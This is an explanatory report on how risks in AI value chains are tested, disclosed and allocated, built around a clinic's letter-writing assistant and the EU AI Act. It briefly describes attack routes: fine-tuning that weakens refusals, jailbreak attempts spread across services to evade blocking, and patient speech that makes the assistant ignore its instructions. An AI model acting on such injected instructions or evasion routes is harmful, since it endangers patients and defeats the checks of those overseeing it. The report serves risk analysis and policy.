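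Researchers have found ways to estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer tests, but most of them suit developers better than deployers. Angell and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected its answers, and corrected for how unlikely the original model was to write them. This method can measure a probability of around one in 10,000 with 500 answers, but it requires the model's weights. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a dangerous answer, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Most of their experiments relied on the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which many hosted services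 don't return.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only ordinary access to a model and as few as 200 tests. They used it to measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. But their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often a failure happens in real use.

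*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a more practical approach for a clinic, which is to concentrate tests where failures cluster. Suppose one letter in 1,000 contains a wrong dose, and all these letters concern the 5% of patients who take the most medicines. A random sample of 300 letters has a 26% chance of including an error. If all 300 concern those patients, the chance is over 99%. The clinic has to guess correctly where the errors are, but its doctors may well be able to.

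### Hidden parts and hidden changes

The clinic sees the letters but usually can't see the system prompt, the filters, the training data or the exact version of the model. A good test result can therefore be misleading. The assistant may do better on published sample consultations than with new patients if the samples were in the model's training data. If one of the host's filters blocks bad outputs during the trial, the clinic may wrongly conclude that the model itself is safe. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that the same model can come with different filters. Microsoft's cloud runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not apply.

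Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine developers disclose about the models they offer through an API. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests is the one it tested. Only Anthropic names the exact version it evaluated, but some of its figures come from other internal versions.

A deployer may not be able to tell from a model's name which version it is using, because some names always point to the latest version. Only two of the nine developers publish a central list of the versions that such names currently refer to. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. A single rater scored the developers using public documents, so the scores measure disclosure and not how often models change.

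A new version of a model can behave very differently from the old one. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version no longer worked through the problem step by step, and it called almost every number composite, which was correct for half of them. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period. OpenAI offered these as separate, dated versions, so the study is not evidence that anyone changed a model in secret, but it does show how quickly a test result can go out of date.

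More recent studies have looked for unannounced changes directly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted model services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply, which normally vary only slightly. Large, sudden shifts pointed to 37 changes at seven of the ten providers, or a little under one per service per year. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they watched. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, which customers might expect to stay the same.

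These changes are only suspected, because no provider confirmed them. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method also can't tell a new model from new hardware or software, and it works only where a service returns probabilities. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them.

A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), detects changes without needing probabilities. It uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two tokens, so even a tiny change to the model shifts the choice between them. Over 23 days, eight of 53 services showed lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters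 to a different model with 14 billion.

Hourly checks with this method would cost about 52 cents per service per year, so almost any integrator could afford them. They would show that something had changed but not whether the letters had got worse. The integrator or the clinic would have to repeat its own tests to find that out.

Those tests should include requirements that nobody thought to put in the prompt. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that after a model update, performance was almost twice as likely to drop sharply on requirements missing from the prompt as on those it stated. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that readers could skim, unless the prompt asked for it. A clinic whose doctors rely on the assistant putting allergies first should therefore ask the integrator to state this in the prompt.

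Changes to the software around a model can also make a product worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Its tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company took more than a week to find the cause of the bug. The API was unaffected, so a customer that tested only the API would have missed the problems.

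*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a similar difference between using Grok 4 on the web and through the API. In October 2025, the web version gave a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science scores ranging from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, its scores were all between 70 and 75, though no version change had been announced. The average score through the API stayed at 24.8.

Users' complaints can reveal such problems, but they are hard to interpret. When infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse in August 2025, the first reports looked much like the usual variation in feedback, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A clinic with only a handful of complaints would have even less evidence for telling a fault from normal variation.

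*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that deployers block each update until it passes their own tests. This works well when the supplier keeps the old version available in the meantime, but it can't stop the supplier from changing what runs underneath a version the clinic has already approved.

### Abilities the product doesn't need

A clinic tests its assistant on referral letters because that is what the assistant will write. But the underlying model may also be able to write phishing emails or explain how to make explosives. Instructions to write referral letters make other outputs less likely, but they don't remove the model's ability to produce them. If doctors can type free-text instructions, they can ask for anything. Patients' words also reach the model through the transcript it reads. Three hundred good letters therefore give the clinic almost no evidence of how the assistant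 will respond to other kinds of requests.

The Kumma bear likewise ran on general models that could discuss far more than a toy needs to.

How much of the model people can reach depends on the interface. An assistant that only copies medicines into fixed fields exposes little of it, while an open text box may give access to anything that the model's safeguards and the product's filters don't block. A clinic can learn roughly how open its product is by making unrelated requests for an afternoon. But it probably can't judge whether an answer about a pathogen would help an attacker, and it won't ask each question 10,000 times. It has to rely largely on tests further upstream to assess dangerous capabilities.

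### Harms that no single deployment contains

Someone planning a fraud can divide the work among several services. One summarises an employee's public posts, another drafts a friendly email about a deadline, and a third builds a login page. No company sees the fraud because each receives only an ordinary request.

An attacker can also spread attempts across services. At the 99% refusal rate in the earlier example, 100 attempts had a 63% chance of at least one success. If each service blocks a user after five harmful requests, each can correctly calculate that one user has only about a 5% chance of success. But an attacker who makes five attempts on each of 20 services still has a 63% chance, if the attempts are independent. A host that serves all 20 might notice the pattern, but if the services use different hosts, nobody may be able to.

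Other harms consist of effects too small to notice in one place. Suppose a clinic refers 1,000 patients a year to two hospitals, half to each, and the assistant's wording makes doctors slightly favour the larger one, which then receives 510 patients instead of 500. That number typically varies by about 16 in either direction by chance, and the individual letters may contain no mistakes, so the clinic has no reason to suspect anything.

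Across 1,000 such clinics, the larger hospitals receive 10,000 extra patients a year, while chance would typically account for a difference of only about 500. Their waiting times could grow while smaller hospitals lose work. But the total wouldn't prove the assistant was responsible, since the larger hospitals might have hired more surgeons. A health service would have to compare similar clinics with and without the assistant, using records that no single clinic holds.

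### What deployers are best placed to find

The deployer may still be the best judge, because it knows its users, its own workflow and the law that applies to it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* states that users understand most fully how they will use a product, and therefore what could happen if it fails. For many everyday risks, this knowledge matters more than access to the model.

A few hundred tests are also enough to find common faults. If a fault affects 5% of a clinic's letters, the chance of missing it in 300 letters is about one in five million. The assistant might mishear a regional accent, for example, or leave out a detail that the local hospital requires. Staff can recognise such faults immediately, while a developer might not know they are faults.

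The clinic is also in the best position to measure what share of errors its doctors catch. It could plant wrong doses in 50 draft letters and make sure none of them leaves the clinic. If doctors catch 45, the estimate is 90%, although the true figure could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. Repeating the exercise after six months could show whether doctors have started to trust the assistant too much.

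Local knowledge doesn't help much with a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses, or with a filter the clinic has never heard of. The table shows where each kind of risk is easiest to observe.

| Risk | Where it is easiest to observe | What one deployer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | The model | Whether the product answers unrelated requests |
| Refusals weakened by fine-tuning | The fine-tuned model and the product | Obvious failures |
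| Faults caused by instructions, documents or filters | The product | Bad outputs, but often not their cause |
| Common errors with local users, records or rules | The place of use | Most of them |
| Staff who trust the product too much | The place of use | The share of errors they catch |
| Unannounced changes | The layer that changed | Different outputs, if it repeats its tests |
| A fault in one use in 100,000 | Many deployments together | Usually nothing |
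| Many products failing at once | Many deployments together | Only its own failure |
| Misuse spread over several services | Several services together | Requests that look ordinary |
| Small effects that add up across society | Many deployments together | Nothing beyond normal variation |

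## What must the parties tell one another?

When a clinic can't observe a fault, the developer may already have seen it in testing, or another customer may have complained about it. Information also has to pass up the chain, because a developer can't tell how many errors doctors catch unless the clinic or the integrator shares the figures. The EU's AI Act has far more rules about informing integrators than about informing developers. English clinics fall outside the Act, so suppose the integrator also sells its letter-writing assistant to a clinic in Dublin.

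### What developers owe integrators

The main rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, is that a model's developer must provide documentation to any company that intends to build the model into an AI system, and must keep that documentation up to date. The documentation must give the integrator "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable the integrator to comply with the Act. The Commission's *Recital 101* adds that integrators may need the information to comply with other regulations.

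The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum that the developer must disclose, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters. The developer must also explain how to connect the model to other software, how much text it can take in, the type and source of the training and testing data, and how the developer prepared that data. The list doesn't include error rates, test results or known faults, so an integrator could receive everything on it and still not know how often the model makes up a dose.

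Regulators can get more information than integrators can. Article 53 requires the developer to record the results of its own evaluations and give them to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* similarly marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or integrators.

| Subject | What integrators receive | What only regulators can request |
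|---|---|---|
| Identity | The model's name and the versions that the form covers | Evidence that a model is authentic, such as a digital fingerprint of its files |
| Size | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion parameters | The number of parameters to two significant figures |
| Training data | Its type, its broad origin and how the developer cleaned it | The subjects, regions and languages it covers, and how the developer looked for bias |
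| Training process | The name of any earlier model that the developer modified | The main steps and the reasons for them |

Two of the items in the last column would be useful in Dublin. If the integrator knew which regions and subjects the training data covered, it could guess whether the model would struggle with Irish place names or local drug brands. Evidence of authenticity would help the integrator check that a host was still running the model it had tested.

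The integrator can ask the developer for more information. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits developers to answering such requests within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The commitment applies only when the integrator needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own product, or to comply with the Act. Such a request is probably the integrator's best way to get an error rate for medical summaries. But the developer can still protect trade secrets, and if it has never measured that rate, the chapter doesn't commit it to running a new test. The integrator also has to know what to ask for, which is difficult when it has never heard of the fault.

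If a developer breaks these rules, the integrator can complain to the European Commission. The integrator must identify itself and give reasons, preferably with evidence, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small company may still hesitate to complain about a supplier that its only product depends on.

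Article 53 exempts an open model from the documentation duties if its developer releases it under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and information on its use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. An integrator that fine-tunes a small open model may therefore have no right to documentation under Article 53, although it can examine the model far more closely than a hosted one.

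### Extra duties for high-risk systems

The Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk because they could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Software that screens job applicants is one example. The Dublin assistant may be another, depending on what it does.

A company that turns a general office assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the legal provider of a new high-risk system. Amendments adopted in 2026 set out how the assistant's original supplier must help the company. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the supplier must provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose "known limitations and failure modes", and give targeted technical access, including for testing. For example, if the supplier knows that its assistant often misreads employment dates, it must tell the company.

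The supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This opt-out is reasonable, because a firm that sells software for meeting notes shouldn't have to support every risky use a customer thinks of. But it also means a supplier may not have to disclose a serious fault if its terms clearly prohibit such a change.

These duties apply when somebody changes a finished system. Another paragraph of Article 25 covers an integrator that builds a high-risk product on somebody else's model. The integrator and the developer must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply fully with the Act. That provision has no opt-out, but it doesn't mention failure modes, so the integrator has to negotiate for information about them.

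Firms that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't need such an agreement, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. The developer of a small open model could therefore be exempt from documenting it under Article 53 but still need a written agreement with the maker of a high-risk product that uses it. Such an agreement seems hard to arrange when the maker can download the model without telling the developer.

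Article 25 allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is instead meant to help public bodies buy AI systems.

Missing information can affect people who have no contract with anyone in the chain. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) follows the information from the model's developer to the maker of a hiring tool, and then to a human resources department. The department must tell applicants what role the AI system played and be able to explain the main elements of a decision. If the developer told the tool's maker too little, the department may be unable to give a rejected applicant a proper explanation.

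### Missing contracts, agents and trade secrets

Written agreements work best when a product has a few suppliers that its maker knows. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines what happens in longer chains. Schnurr wrote it for CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, shortly before the amendments to Article 25 took effect.

Microsoft's Copilot, for example, uses OpenAI's models. A firm that builds a hiring tool on Copilot has a contract with Microsoft but may have none with OpenAI. In other chains, a firm may not know who all its upstream suppliers are, and those suppliers may not know that their work is being used in a hiring tool.

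AI agents make this harder because they can choose services while they are running. An agent that assesses job applicants might use an online search engine to look up an applicant's former employer. The results could affect its recommendation, but the search company has no way of knowing this, and nobody could have signed an agreement about that particular search beforehand. The open-source exception in Article 25 probably doesn't cover such a service even if it is free to use, because that doesn't make it open source.

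Suppliers also have reasons to keep information secret. Detailed performance figures could help competitors, and a list of weaknesses could help attackers. A supplier with thousands of customers might receive so many vague requests that it would be slow to answer the important ones. Schnurr suggests that the more a component affects the risk of a customer's product, the more information the customer should be able to request about it.

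He compares two ways of organising the flow of information. In a bilateral arrangement, the maker of the high-risk product deals separately with every supplier. In a chain-based one, the maker deals only with its direct suppliers, and they get the information it needs from their own suppliers. Suppose a hiring tool uses one agent system, which uses four models and five data services. The toolmaker would need ten agreements in the bilateral arrangement, nine of them with firms it has never dealt with, but only one in the chain-based one.

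Schnurr prefers the chain-based arrangement, which is more practical, but information can get lost along the chain. If three firms in a row each pass on 90% of what matters, only 73% arrives. In the earlier sepsis example, the speech firm could warn a hospital that its update mistranscribes some medical terms. The warning would reach the maker of the sepsis tool only if somebody at the hospital realised that the tool relied on the affected records. The law doesn't clearly solve this problem, because Article 25 covers agreements with the maker of the high-risk product but mostly doesn't cover agreements further up the chain.

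Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk product. Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. These limits would protect small firms from duties they couldn't foresee, but would also suit large suppliers of general-purpose AI. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, although the paper presents its conclusions as the author's own.

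His proposals for handling sensitive information are easier to accept. Suppliers would publish general information, share more sensitive details under confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. Somebody could then check a developer's security without revealing its weaknesses to attackers. However, Article 25 doesn't currently allow a supplier to meet its duty by informing a regulator instead of the customer. An integrator told only that an auditor was satisfied would also still lack an error rate for its risk estimate.

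A supplier should send some information without waiting for a request, such as a warning that an update has changed how the model handles tables. Customers have to request other information because only they know they need it, for example when the clinic finds three strange letters in one week. Schnurr recommends that agreements provide for both.

He also lists information that suppliers of high-risk products might share, including a component's average performance, how much that varies between settings, what could make it worse and how the supplier tested the component. These are suggestions, not legal duties, and much of this information is missing from Annex XII. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, similarly recommends that developers'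 reports to downstream companies include the circumstances that could lead to harm.

### Incidents and flaws

If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, its provider must report it to the national authority and investigate. Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer to inform the provider. But Schnurr points out that the Act places no equivalent duty on other firms in the chain to cooperate in the investigation, so their help depends on what the written agreements cover. The Dublin integrator could report a dangerous letter to the authority without the model's developer hearing about it.

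According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers of models with systemic risk who follow the Code must themselves report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if an incident affects critical infrastructure. To do this, they need others in the value chain to tell them about incidents they wouldn't otherwise know of.

Schnurr suggests that the industry build a shared database of incidents, as aviation and cybersecurity have done. Such a database could help with faults that each company sees too rarely to notice a pattern. Existing AI incident databases rely largely on reports from users, who often can't tell which model a product uses.

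Researchers may also find a flaw before it has harmed anyone. In software security, they usually tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. This works less well for a jailbreak that succeeds against models from several developers, because a researcher who tells only one of them leaves the others exposed. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a system of coordinated disclosure for such flaws. Standard report forms would let companies reproduce a problem quickly. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw and promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to all the companies the flaw might affect.

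Suppose a tester finds that a phrase in a patient's speech makes the Dublin assistant ignore its instructions. If the weakness is in the model, many other products built on that model may have it too, and perhaps some built on other models. The tester can tell the integrator, but has no practical way to find the other affected products. A coordinating body could warn the developers, and each developer could warn its customers.

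The Code of Practice, published a few months after the proposal, contains a version of the legal protection. Developers of models with systemic risk must not retaliate against outside evaluators who test in good faith, handle data responsibly and don't disrupt the service. They must also normally let these evaluators publish within 30 business days. These rules help researchers who report to one developer, but they don't create a way to alert the others. In June 2026 Schnurr was still describing a common hub for incidents as something the industry could build.

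### What developers publish

The best measure of developers' openness is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average was 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

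The fall in the average overstates the change in developers' behaviour, because the researchers made several questions stricter, added 55 new ones and kept only nine unchanged. But some developers did stop publishing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Developers also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

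The table shows the average scores for the main downstream subjects.

| Subject | Average score | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream mitigations | 75% | Advice to integrators on responsible use and protection against attacks |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | Prohibited uses and how the developer enforces the rules |
| Model behaviour policy | 67% | What the model should and shouldn't do |
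| Monitoring after release | 43% | Incident reports, ways to report flaws, and legal protection for researchers |
| Impact | 29% | The main products and organisations that use the model |
| Usage data | 25% | How much people use the model, where and for what |

Developers are much more willing to publish rules for their customers than facts about what those customers do. None of the 13 developers published detailed figures on how much people use its main model. Anthropic released an analysis of a million consumer conversations, but these don't show how often a clinic's AI assistant makes mistakes.

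Secrecy is only part of the explanation. IBM and Writer, two of the three highest scorers, disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how, and how much, the models are used. Without that information, a developer can't supply even the number of uses, the first factor in the formula for expected harms.

Information about tests is also uneven. Twelve of the 13 developers published results on what their models can do, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. Three published evidence of how well their safety measures work. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, whereas publishing a risk could help somebody sue the developer.

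The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. But Amazon, which they put in the same group, scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee openness.

The index can't show whether developers meet their duties to integrators, because it measures public information and an integrator may receive more under a contract. It also covers the developers' main models as of May 2025, before the duties in Article 53 began to apply. There is less evidence about what integrators have received since then, though Schnurr reports that they are already asking suppliers for clarity about high-risk products.

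### What the Dublin integrator can get

The table lists what the integrator needs to estimate expected harms. It assumes a hosted model from a developer that has signed the Code.

| What the integrator needs | Why it needs it | Does it have a right to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and prohibited uses | To learn whether the developer allows medical letters | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data | To judge where errors are likely | Yes, in outline |
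| Subjects and regions in the training data | To judge how well the model suits local patients | Only on request, if it can show a need |
| Error rates on similar tasks | To make a first estimate before its own tests | Only on request, if it can show a need and the developer has the figures |
| Known failure modes | To decide what to test | In part. The developer must explain limitations, but the express duty to disclose failure modes applies only when somebody changes a finished system into a high-risk one |
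| Notice of changes to the model | To know when to repeat its tests | In part. The developer must update its documentation, but the Code sets no period of advance notice |
| The host's filters and records | To find the cause of an error | By contract. If the assistant is high-risk, a written agreement must cover what the integrator needs to comply |
| Incidents in other companies' products | To learn about rare errors | No express right |
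| Number of letters and share of errors that doctors catch | To estimate how many errors get through | Mostly by contract with the clinic |
| Harm to patients | To estimate how often a missed error does harm | By contract. If the assistant is high-risk, the clinic must report serious incidents |

Known failure modes may be the most valuable of the items that the integrator can't be sure of getting. The integrator would still need to check a developer's average error rate against the clinic's own letters, but a known failure mode shows it where to look. In the earlier interpreter example, a test of 300 letters would probably miss the fault. If the developer mentions the problem, the integrator can test letters from ten consultations with an interpreter. Even if only half of all such letters were faulty, the chance of missing the fault would be about one in 1,000.

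## Who is responsible when a risk arises between layers?

Good information about a risk doesn't help if every firm that receives it thinks another firm is responsible. Suppose the integrator gives the Dublin assistant a search tool that fetches a patient's prescriptions from the clinic's records. The tool ranks documents by how well they match the conversation, so an old prescription sometimes comes first. The clinic files old and new prescriptions under the same heading. The model tends to rely on the first document it receives, whatever its date. Some letters therefore give a dose that the patient stopped taking a year ago.

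Each party's choice is reasonable on its own, but together the choices produce a dangerous letter. Suppose, using invented figures, that the clinic sends 10,000 letters a month. The search puts an old prescription first for 200 of them, the model uses it in half of those, and doctors catch 90% of the resulting errors. Ten letters a month then leave the clinic with the wrong dose. Any of the three parties could reduce that number.

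| Who acts | What changes | Wrong doses that leave the clinic each month |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | 10 |
| The clinic | Doctors catch 95% of the errors | 5 |
| The developer | The model uses the old prescription in 10% of the 200 letters, not 50% | 2 |
| The integrator | The search removes 95% of the old prescriptions | 0.5 |

The integrator's repair works best here and is probably cheap. A repair by the developer would also help every other product with the same weakness. The clinic's repair would require doctors to spend time on all 10,000 letters. The law has to settle which of the three must act and who pays if a patient is harmed.

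### Somebody else's job

Nobody may notice the fault because each firm can see only so far along the chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. The people who build AI may also think that such faults are not their responsibility. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most accepted that AI could do harm but saw preventing it as someone else's job, usually at another point in the chain.

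People who made general tools found their work too general to judge. One researcher, who had developed a way to optimise models for almost any purpose, could only think of misuses that applied equally to all machine learning. Another interviewee compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer uses to make gun barrels.

An engineer in the middle of the chain built a machine translation demonstration from existing parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying software, because others had written it. He also didn't check the translations for bias, because he thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

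Further downstream, the technical lead of a virtual-reality company could at least choose his customers, but his product ran on a headset and a platform from Facebook, which he didn't trust. He described this as "putting our foundation on sand". A student building software to detect cancer couldn't judge the limits of his X-ray data because he didn't know how the machines produced it, and better documentation might not have helped him.

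Some interviewees did find a way to act. One team made software that detects faces in pictures, and it removed tools that would have made it easy to adapt the software to identify people. Anyone determined could still have done so, but with more work. Widder and Nafus therefore suggest that developers stop asking whether they have full control and ask what their work makes easier or harder.

The interviews are few and predate current chatbots, and the leading developers now test for misuse much more than these engineers did. But the same reasoning would apply to the Dublin case. The developer could blame the search, the integrator could blame the clinic's filing, and the clinic could blame the product. Hopkins and colleagues call this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

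### Models and uses in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for uses of AI systems. The strictest model rules apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. The number of operations depends only on how the developer trained the model, so it's the same whatever the model is later used for.

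The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes rules that depend on a use's level of risk, with four levels from minimal risk to banned practices. High-risk uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and, before selling it, show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. A deployer has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and having competent people oversee the system.

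Article 25(1) decides when somebody else takes over the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's text, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

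The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, although it may still have to help the new one.

A substantial modification is a change not foreseen in the original conformity assessment that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this definition to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu, the answer is unclear, even though the change affects who gets an interview.

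A vendor can change its product without a new assessment if it planned for the change in its first one, so a vendor that described its product narrowly may need to repeat the process.

A change of purpose can turn a general assistant into a high-risk hiring tool without any change to its software. Many companies give all their staff a general assistant, and someone in human resources may use it to summarise CVs before ranking the candidates by hand. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use makes the employer a provider. If it does, many ordinary employers could acquire duties meant for software companies.

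### A fault without a modification

Schnurr's hospital example is harder to fit into Article 25(1). A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before an operation. Its score influences a second system, which advises on anaesthesia, and a third, which warns ward staff when a patient is getting worse. The ward alarm is more sensitive for patients with a high risk score, so that staff don't get too many alarms about the others. A fourth system uses the alarm's output to help allocate beds.

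The maker of the risk score then releases a routine update, planned for in its original assessment, that makes the score more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose the hospital operates on 10,000 people a year and the update moves 500 of them from high risk to low risk. Those 500 now get a less sensitive ward alarm, although nobody has tested the alarm with the new scores.

The update is probably not a substantial modification, because its maker foresaw it. The alarm's maker has changed nothing. Under Article 25(1), responsibility moves when somebody rebrands, modifies or repurposes a system, and nobody here has done so in the legal sense. The Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system after sale could still reveal the problem, but only after the alarm has started to miss patients.

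Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. Such checks would catch gradual change within one product, but not necessarily this fault, which a single update caused in somebody else's product.

### The one-third test

A company that modifies a model can also become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. By the guidelines' practical test, a company normally counts as a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Its duties then cover only what it changed.

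A standard estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, 1,600 harmless examples were often enough to weaken the same model's refusals. If each example is 500 tokens long, one pass through them takes:

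6 × 8 billion × 800,000 = 3.8 × 10¹⁶ operations

That is about one six-millionth of what the test requires. Even much larger projects will usually fall short. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The research also covered other improvements, including better tools and prompts. Most of the improvements it examined raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

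The test is easy to apply and spares small firms from duties designed for model developers. But it's a poor guide to risk, because the changes that weaken a model's refusals often need the least training. The search in the Dublin assistant doesn't count, since it involves no training. The assistant's integrator has duties as the provider of a system if the assistant is high-risk, but otherwise the Act requires very little of the integrator.

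### What applies in December 2026

The duties on models already apply, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed most of the high-risk rules. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as they stood in the proposal: 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

| Rules | Who has the duties | When they apply |
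|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Developers | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | Firms that supply or use such systems | From December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and exams | Providers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | Providers and deployers | From 2 August 2028 |

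Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so for at least another year it won't require a supplier to tell the maker of a hiring tool about known failure modes, or require the two firms to have a written agreement. The developer must still document its model. But the Act doesn't yet require the toolmaker to assess the finished tool, or the employer to oversee it in the way the high-risk rules will.

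Other laws fill part of the gap. An employer that discriminates breaks equality law whatever software it uses, and a doctor who signs a careless letter can be negligent. Data protection and medical device laws also apply. These laws mostly regulate a decision, a type of data or a type of product, so a fault in the connection between two firms' software may get no attention until it has harmed someone.

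Companies that want to prepare early have little official guidance. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, with others to follow, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In June, Schnurr still listed the guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain as forthcoming.

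The Dublin assistant might stay outside the high-risk rules even after 2028 if its maker intends it only to draft letters and medical device law doesn't require an outside body to check it.

### Who pays the patient

A patient who becomes ill after taking an old dose can also use product liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI and software that customers use online. The patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

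The integrator is the manufacturer of the assistant, so the patient would normally sue it first. The developer, in the position of a component maker, is also liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective, provided the integrator built the model in or agreed to its inclusion. But a component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product. The developer would argue that the model handled the documents it received correctly and that the fault lay in the search. The patient could reply that a model sold for medical work should account for the date on a prescription.

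If both firms are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and the firms can then dispute their shares. The firms can agree by contract who finally pays, but that agreement can't take away the patient's claim.

The directive also makes a claim easier to prove. A patient can't see what the search returned on a particular day, but a court can order the company to disclose it if the claim is plausible. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the patient has shown that this is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

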